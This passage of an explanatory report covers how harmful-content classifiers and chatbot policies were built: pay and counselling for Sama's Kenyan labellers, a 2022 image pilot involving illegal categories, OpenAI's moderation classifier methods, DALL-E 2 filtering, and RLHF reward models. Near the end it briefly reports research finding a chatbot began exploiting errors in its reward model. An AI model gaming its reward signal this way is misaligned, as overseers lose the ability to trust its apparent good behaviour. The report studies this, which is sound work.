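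Sama replied that workers on the project could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. The Wall Street Journal reported a nearly identical range, $1.50 to $3.75. Mathenge remembered the pay as much lower, about $1 an hour and sometimes less.

Perrigo's figure for agents is well supported. Basic salary and bonus together came to about $240 a month, or $1.33 an hour over twenty nine-hour shifts. Mathenge's figure is close to the 94 cents an hour that the basic salary alone would give. Sama's upper figure of $3.74 an hour is harder to reconcile with its own statements. Sama told the news site Quartz that it paid $210 to $323 a month, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). Over the same hours, that would be $1.17 to $1.79 an hour, whereas $3.74 an hour would come to $673 a month.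 A few team leaders may have earned that much, but agents, who made up most of the teams, almost certainly did not.

Agents took home 11% to 16% of OpenAI's $12.50 hourly fee by Perrigo's figures, and 30% by Sama's highest figure. Sama said the fee also covered premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. How much was left for Sama after those costs is unknown.

OpenAI told TheWrap that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour, and told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known how small a fraction of its payments reached the workers. In the first statement, OpenAI seems to confuse a service fee with a wage. It was buying a managed service, which always costs more than the workers' wages, and it could have asked Sama what those wages were.

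### The price of a label

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. That may well be true, since Sama managed the workers and paid the commission for speed.

The price of a label depends heavily on which account is correct. OpenAI paid $112.50 for a nine-hour shift, of which an agent on $1.32 an hour took home $11.88. The table assumes that agents read for the whole shift, without breaks or training.

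| Passages per shift | Time per passage | Cost to OpenAI | Agent's pay per passage | Passages for $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7.7 minutes | $1.61 | 17 cents | 124,000 |
| 150 | 3.6 minutes | $0.75 | 8 cents | 267,000 |
| 250 | 2.2 minutes | $0.45 | 5 cents | 444,000 |

All three speeds are physically possible. The passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. A person reading 240 words a minute could finish 250 passages in a shift if the passages averaged about 500 words, but would have hardly any time to think about the labels. The Wall Street Journal reported that the early passages were no more than two sentences long and that later ones ran to five or six paragraphs. Workers may have labelled far more passages a day at the start than at the end, and the two sides may be describing different months.

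The reported volume is a rough check on these speeds, and it fits Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift best. Perrigo wrote of "tens of thousands" of passages. The full $200,000 budget would have bought at least 124,000 at any of these speeds, but OpenAI did not pay all of it because the contracts ended early. OpenAI put the contracts' value at "about $150,000 over the course of the partnership", which would buy 93,000 passages at 70 a shift, 200,000 at 150 and 333,000 at 250.

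This is far from proof. If two people labelled each passage, there would be half as many passages as labels, and some paid hours also went to training and meetings. If OpenAI got 50,000 labelled passages for its $150,000, each one cost $3, well above any price in the table.

The staffing figures don't quite match the budget either. Three dozen people working full time at $12.50 an hour would have cost about $81,000 a month and used up the whole $200,000 in under eleven weeks, yet the work went on for about five months and the contracts were meant to last a year. Sama presumably did not bill separately for analysts and team leaders, and some of the others may have worked on OpenAI's text only part of the time. Any total calculated from the hourly rate is therefore approximate, though the rate itself is reliable.

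Even the largest of these estimates is much smaller than the 1.2 million judgements that crowd workers made about Wikipedia comments, though Sama's passages were often far longer than a comment.

### A question about consent

In early March 2022 a Sama employee was labelling an explicit story in which one character clearly does not consent at first but later seems to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

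Her question arose from a gap in the instructions. The category name "sexual violence" does not settle whether a label describes the whole passage or its worst part, or whether apparent consent later on changes the label. Without an answer, she would have had to decide for herself. If a colleague with a similar story decided differently, the classifier would receive two nearly identical examples with opposite labels. With many such pairs, it would score all of these stories at around 0.5, which is useless for deciding whether to block one. Markov and colleagues also write that imprecise instructions make annotators rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels confuse the model. Even if everyone on the team guessed the same way, the classifier would learn a rule that nobody at OpenAI had chosen.

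One missing reply is weak evidence that OpenAI generally neglected its annotators' questions. Sama had already given notice by then and delivered its last batch that month, so the researchers may have had little reason to answer. The story would have been a positive example for the general sexual category whatever the reply, because the taxonomy that Markov and colleagues published counts both legal erotica and depictions of illegal sexual acts as undesired sexual content. The reply would have mattered more for deciding whether the story also counted as violence, or for a product that allowed erotica but prohibited depictions of rape.

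### Counselling

All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the counselling sessions were unhelpful, and that pressure to be productive made them rare. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama called it "incorrect" that workers had only group sessions, and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually and in groups.

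OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and let them refuse any work without penalty. It also told TheWrap that Sama's "commitment to good practices" was one reason it chose the firm.

The workers who gave their names were just as critical of the sessions. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that they lasted between 30 minutes and an hour and consisted of basic questions, such as how his day had been. Mathenge told TheWrap that the counsellor did not seem qualified. In their July 2023 petition to Kenya's parliament, the four claimed to have received no psychosocial support at all, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. That conflicts with Okinyi's and Mathenge's accounts, unless they meant no adequate support. Most likely,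 Sama provided counselling that the workers found hard to attend and of little use.

The four also complained that their temporary contracts did not properly describe the job, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. If so, the right to refuse work could have helped them only after they had started reading the material.

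OpenAI's account of its role changed during 2023. In January it said Sama was responsible for the workers' mental health. In July it told ITWeb Africa that it sets its own "ethical and wellness standards" for annotators. OpenAI may have written those standards after the Sama project. If they already applied during the project, OpenAI does not seem to have checked whether Sama met them.

### The image pilot

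In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project, in which its staff had to find sexual and violent images instead of labelling text that OpenAI had sent. According to a billing document, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. The total is exactly 63 hours at $12.50, so Sama probably charged its usual hourly rate.

OpenAI used short codes for the type and severity of an image. The billing document listed some of the images as C4, the code for child sexual abuse, and others as C3 or V3, the codes for other extreme sexual and violent material. Some of these images were illegal under US law.

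OpenAI did not tell Perrigo what the images were for, saying only that labelling harmful images was "a necessary step" in making its tools safer. The likely purpose was to train a classifier to remove such images from training data, since OpenAI's statement also mentioned "pretraining filters" and the company was building the image generator DALL-E 2 at the time. The pilot appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT.

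The two companies disagree about how the pilot came to include illegal material. Sama said the original agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after work had begun. Sama's East African team raised concerns, and the company stopped the pilot at once. Sama also said that the employees dealing with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper checks, and that it had dismissed people as a result.

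OpenAI said it had never wanted C4 images, did not need them for its filters, and had told Sama so as soon as it learned what Sama had tried to collect. It called the episode a miscommunication. OpenAI first confirmed that the 1,400 images included some in the C4 category, then said in a second statement that it had not opened the images and so could not confirm this. In its first statement, OpenAI may have just been repeating the codes that Sama had put on the batch.

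Both companies could be telling the truth about the instructions. A taxonomy of harmful images has to include illegal ones, so that annotators know what to do if they find them. But if a client sends a vendor the same taxonomy when asking it to collect examples, the vendor may read every category as part of the order. This is a guess, but it would explain how OpenAI could have listed illegal categories without wanting such images. Even then, OpenAI should have excluded those images in writing before the search began, and Sama should have asked before collecting any.

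### The early cancellation

Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labelling. It publicly blamed the image request. But all four of Perrigo's interviewees said managers had told them the reason was TIME's February 14 story about low pay and trauma among Sama's Facebook moderators. Three days after the story appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior executives on Slack, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work."

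The timing of her message suggests that the publicity mattered. Other clients were already uneasy, and a Lufthansa subsidiary wanted Sama to remove traces of their relationship from its website, then stopped doing business with it. But the pilot took place in the same month, and a company already in the news over violent videos had good reason to drop a client whose instructions mentioned illegal images. Both probably contributed, and the surviving evidence cannot show which came first.

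In late February 2022, human resources staff told the workers that the project would end early. One worker recalled being told that Sama no longer wanted to expose employees to such material, and replying that the work was how they supported their families. Most of the three dozen workers moved to other projects and lost the $70 monthly bonus, which made up 29% of an agent's combined basic salary and bonus. Others lost their jobs. Labelling continued for a few more weeks, and Sama delivered the last batch in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

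### Sama's exit from language work

On January 10, 2023, eight days before Perrigo's investigation appeared, Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and natural language processing (work on text) by March and concentrate on labelling images and video for computer vision. It declined to renew its moderation contract with Facebook, which was worth $3.9 million, almost twenty times as much as OpenAI's three contracts combined. Some 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs, and Sama promised severance pay and 12 months of "well-being support".

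In the statement TIME published then, Sama attributed the decision to the economic climate and a need to operate more efficiently. Sama also told Perrigo that it had spent the previous year moving clients elsewhere. That could be true of the months after the OpenAI cancellation, but Sama was still starting new work for OpenAI in February 2022.

Sama's staff still encountered disturbing material after the company left text and moderation work, because computer vision also requires people to look at images, as the footage from Meta's smart glasses later showed. Nzomo (2026), in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*, described the contract that Meta ended that year as covering content moderation as well as annotation. If that is accurate, Sama never fully left moderation.

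### How much of the classifier came from Nairobi

OpenAI does not disclose the names of its outsourcing partners, and it is still unclear whether other vendors labelled text for the same detector. Perrigo told CJR that Sama was the only one "that we know of". Others could easily have gone unreported, since Sama's role became public only because Perrigo was already investigating the firm for something else.

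How much the classifier depended on Sama's labels is equally uncertain. Markov and colleagues trained theirs on several kinds of text, including samples of real traffic, public datasets and passages written by a language model, and they do not say how many labels came from any one vendor. They also had some labels redone when checks turned up mistakes. ChatGPT came out eight months after Sama's last delivery, which gave OpenAI time to add many labels from elsewhere or replace Sama's. To measure what Sama's labels contributed, someone would have to retrain the classifier without them and compare the results.

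Hao said on The Wall Street Journal's podcast that the workers were "basically making ChatGPT safe for tens of millions of users". OpenAI made the more modest and better-supported claim that the workers contributed to a detector and to the filtering of training data. Hao also said that OpenAI had done much of ChatGPT's safety work in English, so harmful answers were more likely to get through in other languages, including Swahili, Kairu's native language.

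## From written policy to trained classifier, step by step

In August 2022, five months after Sama delivered its last batch, OpenAI released a paper by Markov and colleagues on how it had built a harmful-content classifier for its own traffic. The paper covers the process from the wording of the policy to the finished model, and is still the fullest public account of it.

The classifier is no longer in service. It ran behind OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a free service that returns scores for text developers send. OpenAI shut down the last text-only models there on October 27, 2025, according to its *Deprecations*. The method has lasted longer. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers the current model's training data in one paragraph and refers readers to the 2022 paper for details.

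The paper names no vendor, but it refers to "our data vendors", and the plural suggests that Sama was one of several suppliers.

### Categories and grades

The taxonomy has five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Sexual content, hate and violence also have grades of severity.

| Category | Undesired | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | S3: involves minors; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic or contextual, such as sex education |
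| Hate | H2: threats or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group; H0.b: hate speech quoted in order to comment on it |
| Violence | V2: extremely graphic; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depiction in context |

The classifier produces eight scores, one for each main category and one each for S3, H2 and V2. Annotators therefore make finer distinctions than the classifier does.

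The permitted grades are useful because they cover text that resembles a violation but is allowed. In the Wikipedia project, a comment that only quoted someone else's insult seems to have counted as an attack. An annotator using OpenAI's taxonomy can label such a quotation H0.b, and the classifier then trains on hateful words labelled "not hate". Markov and colleagues also found that subcategories reduced disagreement between annotators.

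Some problems remain even with the grades. "I will kill you" counts as violence, though it may be ordinary dialogue in a thriller. The S2 grade follows US law most closely, and much of the data came from a US context.

### Instructions and calibration sessions

The labelling instructions could not settle every borderline case in advance, so the team held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous items and those on which the external annotators and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed. After each round, it rewrote the instructions, adding examples and sharper definitions.

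Suppose a message says that a referee "should be shot" for a bad decision. Some annotators label it V1, as support for violence, and others treat it as a figure of speech. In a session, participants would choose one answer and add the example to the instructions. Such sessions could have settled the Sama employee's unanswered question about consent.

Markov and colleagues give no agreement figures from before and after the sessions, so their belief that the sessions helped rests on experience. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with detailed guidelines is better evidence for the same idea. Sessions also have a drawback, because every change to a rule may leave older labels out of date.

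### The first examples

A classifier can help people find harmful messages to label, but only once someone has trained it. Public datasets supplied some of the first examples, including about half of the training comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions. There was little public data on self-harm or graphic violence, so the team had GPT-3 write some examples.

The prompts came from a template. For self-harm, it specified the narrator, the narrator's age, the kind of text (a forum post, for example), the standard of spelling and a random word that had to appear. The random details made the texts more varied. The template also banned the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would have to learn from the rest of the text. These examples were used to train both the first version of the classifier and the annotators.

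### Choosing what people read

Harmful messages were rare in OpenAI's traffic. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hate with threats. OpenAI therefore used active learning, using the current model to help choose what people label next.

Each cycle began with a large random sample of production messages, meaning real messages from OpenAI's users. The team masked personal information and had the latest model score every message. Three streams then selected messages for labelling:

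- The random stream took messages regardless of score, so that part of the data still resembled ordinary traffic.
- The high-score stream took messages that scored above a threshold in some category.
- The uncertain stream took messages with scores closest to 0.5.

The uncertain messages are valuable because, with the cross-entropy penalty described earlier, the correction from each example is proportional to the gap between its score and its label. A harmless message that scores 0.03 produces a correction of only 0.03, while a message that scores 0.52 produces one of about 0.5, whichever label it gets. The random stream is the least productive, but it is the only one that can turn up harmful messages that the model scores near zero.

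The team then weighted groups of messages by the square root of their size so that no single type of source dominated. If one group had 10,000 messages and another had 100, the ratio between them would fall from 100:1 to 10:1.

To test active learning, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round the current model scored 500,000 production messages, and the team chose about 2,000 of them to label. They repeated the exercise choosing messages at random. The table converts their percentages into the number of messages an annotator would find among 2,000.

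| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate | 0.6 (0.03%) | 13 (0.67%) |
| Self-harm | 1.8 (0.09%) | 37 (1.85%) |
| Graphic violence | 5 (0.25%) | 85 (4.27%) |
| Sexual content | 30 (1.49%) | 511 (25.53%) |
| Any undesired category | 69 (3.4%) | 809 (40.5%) |

At these rates, collecting 1,000 examples of threatening hate would take about 3.3 million labels with random selection and 150,000 with active learning. Even 150,000 is a lot, and most of the other steps in the process exist because such content is rare.

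The paper reports a 22-fold gain for threatening hate, but this figure is rough. If the percentages describe the 6,000 or so messages from all three rounds, random selection found about two examples of threatening hate and could easily have found one or four. The advantage is still clear, since it was at least tenfold in every category. The classifiers trained on actively chosen messages also scored higher in every category after three rounds.

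Active learning still left most of the rare material unread. At the rate seen under random selection, 500,000 messages would include about 150 with threatening hate, and each round of active learning found about 13. It also raised the share of harmful messages that annotators read, from one in 29 under random selection to two in five.

### Auditing the annotators

Markov and colleagues found simple accuracy almost useless for judging the quality of labels, because an annotator who never marked anything as self-harm would still be right about 99.91% of random messages.

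Instead, for each category, they drew 10 items that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 to which the model gave a probability above 50%. Checking the items labelled harmful reveals false alarms, and checking the model's suspects reveals misses. An internal auditor labelled all 20, and the team treated the auditor's labels as correct when it calculated F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

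Here *TP* (true positives) is the number of items that both the annotators and the auditor call harmful, *FP* (false positives) is the number that only the annotators call harmful, and *FN* (false negatives) is the number that only the auditor calls harmful.

Suppose both sides call 14 of the 20 items harmful, and the annotators wrongly mark 2 others as harmful and miss 3 harmful ones. F1 is then 28/33, or about 0.85. F1 ignores the last item, which both sides call harmless, so a large amount of harmless content cannot inflate the score. The annotator who never marks self-harm has no true positives and scores 0.

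Twenty items is a small sample. Missing one more of those harmful items would have lowered F1 to 0.81, so one audit cannot distinguish a good team from a slightly worse one. The audit also cannot find harm that both the annotators and the model overlook, because such an item would never be in the sample. It was mainly useful because separate scores for each category showed OpenAI where annotators needed retraining.

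### Finding wrong labels

Some wrong labels still got through. To find them, the team occasionally split the training data in half, trained a separate model on each half, and had each model score the other half. The split matters because a model can memorise a wrong label from its own training data and then reproduce it.

The team flagged every item where the model's prediction contradicted the label, and auditors checked a random sample of the flagged items. If more than 30% of the checked labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. For example, if the team flagged 2,000 items and auditors found 70 wrong labels in a sample of 200 (35%), annotators would relabel all 2,000. If auditors found only 50 (25%), the labels would stay, although about 500 of them would probably be wrong.

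This procedure is good at finding inconsistent labels, but it cannot find a mistake that all the annotators make.

### Training on two kinds of text

The classifier started as a small GPT model. The team replaced its final layer with eight small networks, one for each score, so a single message could count as both hate and violence. They found that the scores interfered with one another less when each had its own network than when they all shared one.

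Public examples were a poor match for OpenAI's traffic. They were mostly short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while production messages were much longer and often included sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. To make the public labels more useful, the team added a second network, called a critic, that tries to tell the two sources apart. The critic receives the model's internal representation of a message, $f_z(x)$, and turns it into a number, $f_d(f_z(x))$. It trains to make the average number for public text as different as possible from the average for production text:

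$$L_d = \left|\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{public}}\, f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{production}}\, f_d(f_z(x)) \,\right|$$

Meanwhile the main model trains to keep both its classification penalty $L_c$ and the critic's gap small:

$$\min \left\{ L_c + \lambda \max L_d \right\}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

If even a well-trained critic can barely distinguish labelled tweets from production messages, the representation contains little information about where a message came from. What the classifier learns from the tweets is then more likely to work on production messages. This technique, domain adversarial training, needs production messages but no labels for them, which keeps labelling costs down.

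### What each kind of data added

Markov and colleagues trained three classifiers. They trained the first on about 90,000 public examples, including some web text that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. They added 69,000 synthetic examples for the second, and a further 60,000 labelled production messages for the third. The table shows each classifier's AUPRC on production messages, without the critic.

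| Category | Public | + synthetic | + production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The labelled production messages made by far the biggest difference for self-harm, where the score rose from 0.086 to 0.621. Unlike the other examples, they came from the traffic the classifier would have to handle.

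The 69,000 synthetic examples seem to have been meant mainly to correct bias in the hate category, so the same row does not show that synthetic text is nearly worthless for self-harm. An early version of the classifier had scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team therefore wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. The classifier then had to learn that neither an identity word nor a negative adjective is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. This would explain why the examples helped with hate and did little for self-harm.

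For rare categories, the team also showed GPT-3 a few real harmful examples, had it write similar ones, and sent the results to annotators. Markov and colleagues report a "nontrivial" improvement from this but give no separate figure for it.

Adding synthetic examples that annotators had not labelled made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones and assumed that each text matched its prompt, so they labelled anything GPT-3 wrote in response to a request for hateful text as "hate". They suspect that wrong labels caused the decline, and that noisy data helps only when a developer has almost no other data. The result may not hold for models that write better than GPT-3, and some later developers have trained classifiers mainly on model-written text.

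The critic was most useful early on. With public data alone, it raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the labelled production messages were included, it added only 0.011, and it lowered the hate score from 0.843 to 0.818.

The exact figures for rare categories may be imprecise. The test set had about 5,500 production messages, and a random sample of that size would include about five cases of self-harm. The team may well have chosen a sample with more such cases, but it did not describe its selection method in the paper. Chance could easily explain a difference of 0.011, but probably not a jump from 0.086 to 0.621.

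### The comparison with Perspective

Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Jigsaw's Perspective on several public test sets. These are some of the AUPRC scores:

| Test set and category | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set, hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's test set, violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Jigsaw, toxic | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Jigsaw, threat | 0.749 | 0.614 |
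| Jigsaw, identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| TweetEval, hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| TweetEval, offensive | 0.792 | 0.702 |
| Stormfront, hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's classifier did better in every category of its own test set that both systems could score, and Perspective did better in four of the five categories on Jigsaw's. Most of the difference comes from how each system defines its categories. Perspective's "threat" score covers stated intentions to hurt someone, while OpenAI's "violence" category also covers graphic description. OpenAI's test therefore counts a gory passage with no threat in it as a miss for Perspective, even if Perspective scored it as Jigsaw intended. OpenAI had no category for general toxicity, so the researchers used its harassment score instead on Jigsaw's test.

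Hate is the fairest category to compare, because both systems cover it and two of the test sets came from outside both companies. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on both sets, by 0.051 on TweetEval and 0.030 on Stormfront. These leads are modest, and the Stormfront set has only 478 items. A developer choosing between the two systems would have learned more by checking which taxonomy was closer to its own policy.

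### What the classifier got wrong

To find out which words the classifier relied on, the team deleted words from harmful training examples one at a time while the score stayed at 0.8 or above. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the classifier was usually responding to unsafe content.

The other 3% revealed several faults. Full stops sometimes contributed to the score. Some fragments were nearly as long as the original example, a sign that the model had memorised it. The classifier was also weak on misspelled words.

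Identity words were a persistent problem, as they had been for Jigsaw. The classifier sometimes scored the phrase "all immigrants." as hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with those words were hateful. When staff looked for weaknesses before a release, they found that the hash sign raised hate scores. Much of the hateful training text came from datasets containing only tweets, so the classifier had apparently learned to associate hashtags with hate. The team added synthetic examples and changed the mix of sources, but the finished model could still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her".

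Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier in those languages, so a developer serving Swahili speakers in 2022 had no good reason to trust its scores.

### Filtering images for DALL·E 2

Before training DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, OpenAI used a similar process to remove violent and sexual images from a training set of hundreds of millions. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, improved the classifier by active learning, and ran it on the whole training set.

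Active learning took two forms. In one, people labelled images that the classifier had marked as harmful, to reduce false alarms. OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly all the harmful images and many harmless ones. Most of the images labellers saw were therefore harmless, which limited their exposure to harmful content, but this method could not find the harmful images that the classifier missed.

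To find harmful images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, holding back a different part of the labelled data each time, and noted which harmful images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label them. This addresses a weakness of the text process, which could find harm that the model scored near zero only through the random stream.

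For the final filter OpenAI favoured recall over precision, reasoning that a developer can always teach a model more later but cannot easily make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the hundreds of millions of images in the collection, or at least ten million. Most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

The mistakes also affected men and women unevenly. The filter cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and captions containing "man" by 6%. In a test on GLIDE, an earlier image generator, the model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women when asked for "a ceo", and the model trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the unfiltered data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifier itself may have been biased.

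OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had thinned out. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections, to estimate the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered one. Each image's weight in training was then

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

so an image with *p* = 0.8 counted four times. To see why this works, take a collection that is half cats and half dogs, and a filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs fall from a half to a third of the collection, so their weight is 1.5 (1/2 divided by 1/3). Cats rise to two thirds and get a weight of 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

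With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original levels. The weights make the model learn more from the remaining pictures of women, but these may be less varied than the originals, and the weights cannot restore what the filter removed. OpenAI later loosened its filters for DALL·E 3, partly to reduce this bias, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions that the filter may have learned its own biases.

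Academic researchers have tried to cut the human part of image labelling much further. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, trained a first classifier for disturbing images, ran it over 99.2 million Flickr photographs and kept those with high scores. A person labelled 1,000 images of each class, and a program gave many of the rest the same label as the labelled images they most resembled. The program assigned 92.54% of the labels, and the final classifier was 1.94% more accurate than the best earlier one. The risk is that an image can resemble the labelled images of one class but belong to the other, and no person would check it.

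### The moderation endpoint today

At launch, the endpoint was free only for text generated by OpenAI's own models, according to *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The current model, released in September 2024, builds on GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text and is free for any developer. It has 13 categories, including two new ones for advice on committing crimes, but only six of the 13 work on images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports better results than the previous model in 98% of the 40 languages tested, with a sixfold gain in Telugu. OpenAI also calibrated the scores, so they should correspond more closely to the probability that a message breaks the rules.

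OpenAI published test scores for this model in June 2026, using a test set based on the public one from 2022. OpenAI must have relabelled or extended the set to cover the new categories, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Threatening hate | 0.727 | 0.711 |
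| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |

The scores for violence and harassment rose a lot, but those for hate did not improve, even though the underlying model was far more capable. Perhaps the remaining errors on hate are mostly cases where the labels are debatable, which a better model could not fix.

OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, gives the example of a war film frame that the model flags for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. OpenAI advises developers to use scores as signals for their own policies instead of blocking content automatically. Even a chatbot's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful request.

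The endpoint does not handle suspected images of child sexual abuse. For these, OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate classifier, released on November 16, 2026. The company trained it on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This is much safer than having a vendor's staff search for images, as Sama's did in the 2022 pilot. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). By that estimate, its precision would be nearly double that of the existing tool.

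OpenAI also published the classifier's results by racial group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that it detected about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other groups reported. Competing classifiers may be better or worse in this respect, but their makers do not publish the figures.

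## Labelling chatbot answers so that models follow a policy

Developers paid annotators to judge a chatbot's answers so that the model would learn which reply to give. A classifier can flag a message about self-harm, but it can't be used to choose a good reply if it only detects prohibited content. Someone who writes that they see no point in going on might get a kind answer with a helpline number, a lecture or a one-line refusal, and such a classifier could pass all three.

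Sama's staff had sorted passages that someone else selected. Annotators who work on chatbots often write the prompt themselves, sometimes to provoke a bad answer, and then compare newly generated answers. They also apply a different kind of policy, one about what the model should do. A hateful question can have a good answer, so labelling the question reveals little about whether the model followed the policy.

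### From one judgement to a trained chatbot

An annotator reads a prompt and two or more answers from the model, then picks the best answer, following written instructions. Each choice is one item of preference data.

The developer then trains a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for each answer. If answers A and B get the numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

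$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the reward model predicts that 73% of annotators would choose A. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other. This is the same cross-entropy penalty used to train the toxicity classifiers, applied here to pairs of answers.

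Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. This reflects a gap in the data, because labellers pick the better of two answers even when both are dangerous. Their choices don't show whether either answer was acceptable.

In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this stage at OpenAI for 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, without human labels. Through the reward model, annotators' choices therefore affect far more answers than the annotators read.

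The reward model's mistakes spread in the same way. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each reward:

$$\beta \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}, \qquad \beta = 0.02$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of the answer before and after this training. An answer that has become 1,000 times more likely gets a penalty of 0.14, so training can change the chatbot a lot, but only when the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

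In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against the first reward model and scored it with both. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's score rose above the second's, which suggests that the chatbot had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model.

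### Eighty written answers

OpenAI's early project PALMS trained GPT-3 on 80 questions paired with written answers, without using comparisons. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, first wrote down a position on each of eight sensitive topics. Their position on health, for example, was that the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. They then wrote the questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and technology and 10 aimed at GPT-3's weak spots. A professional writer they hired wrote the answers, following outlines for the 10 targeted questions.

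Surge AI supplied the people who tested the result. Three evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. These are average ratings for the largest model on four of the topics:

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
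| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |

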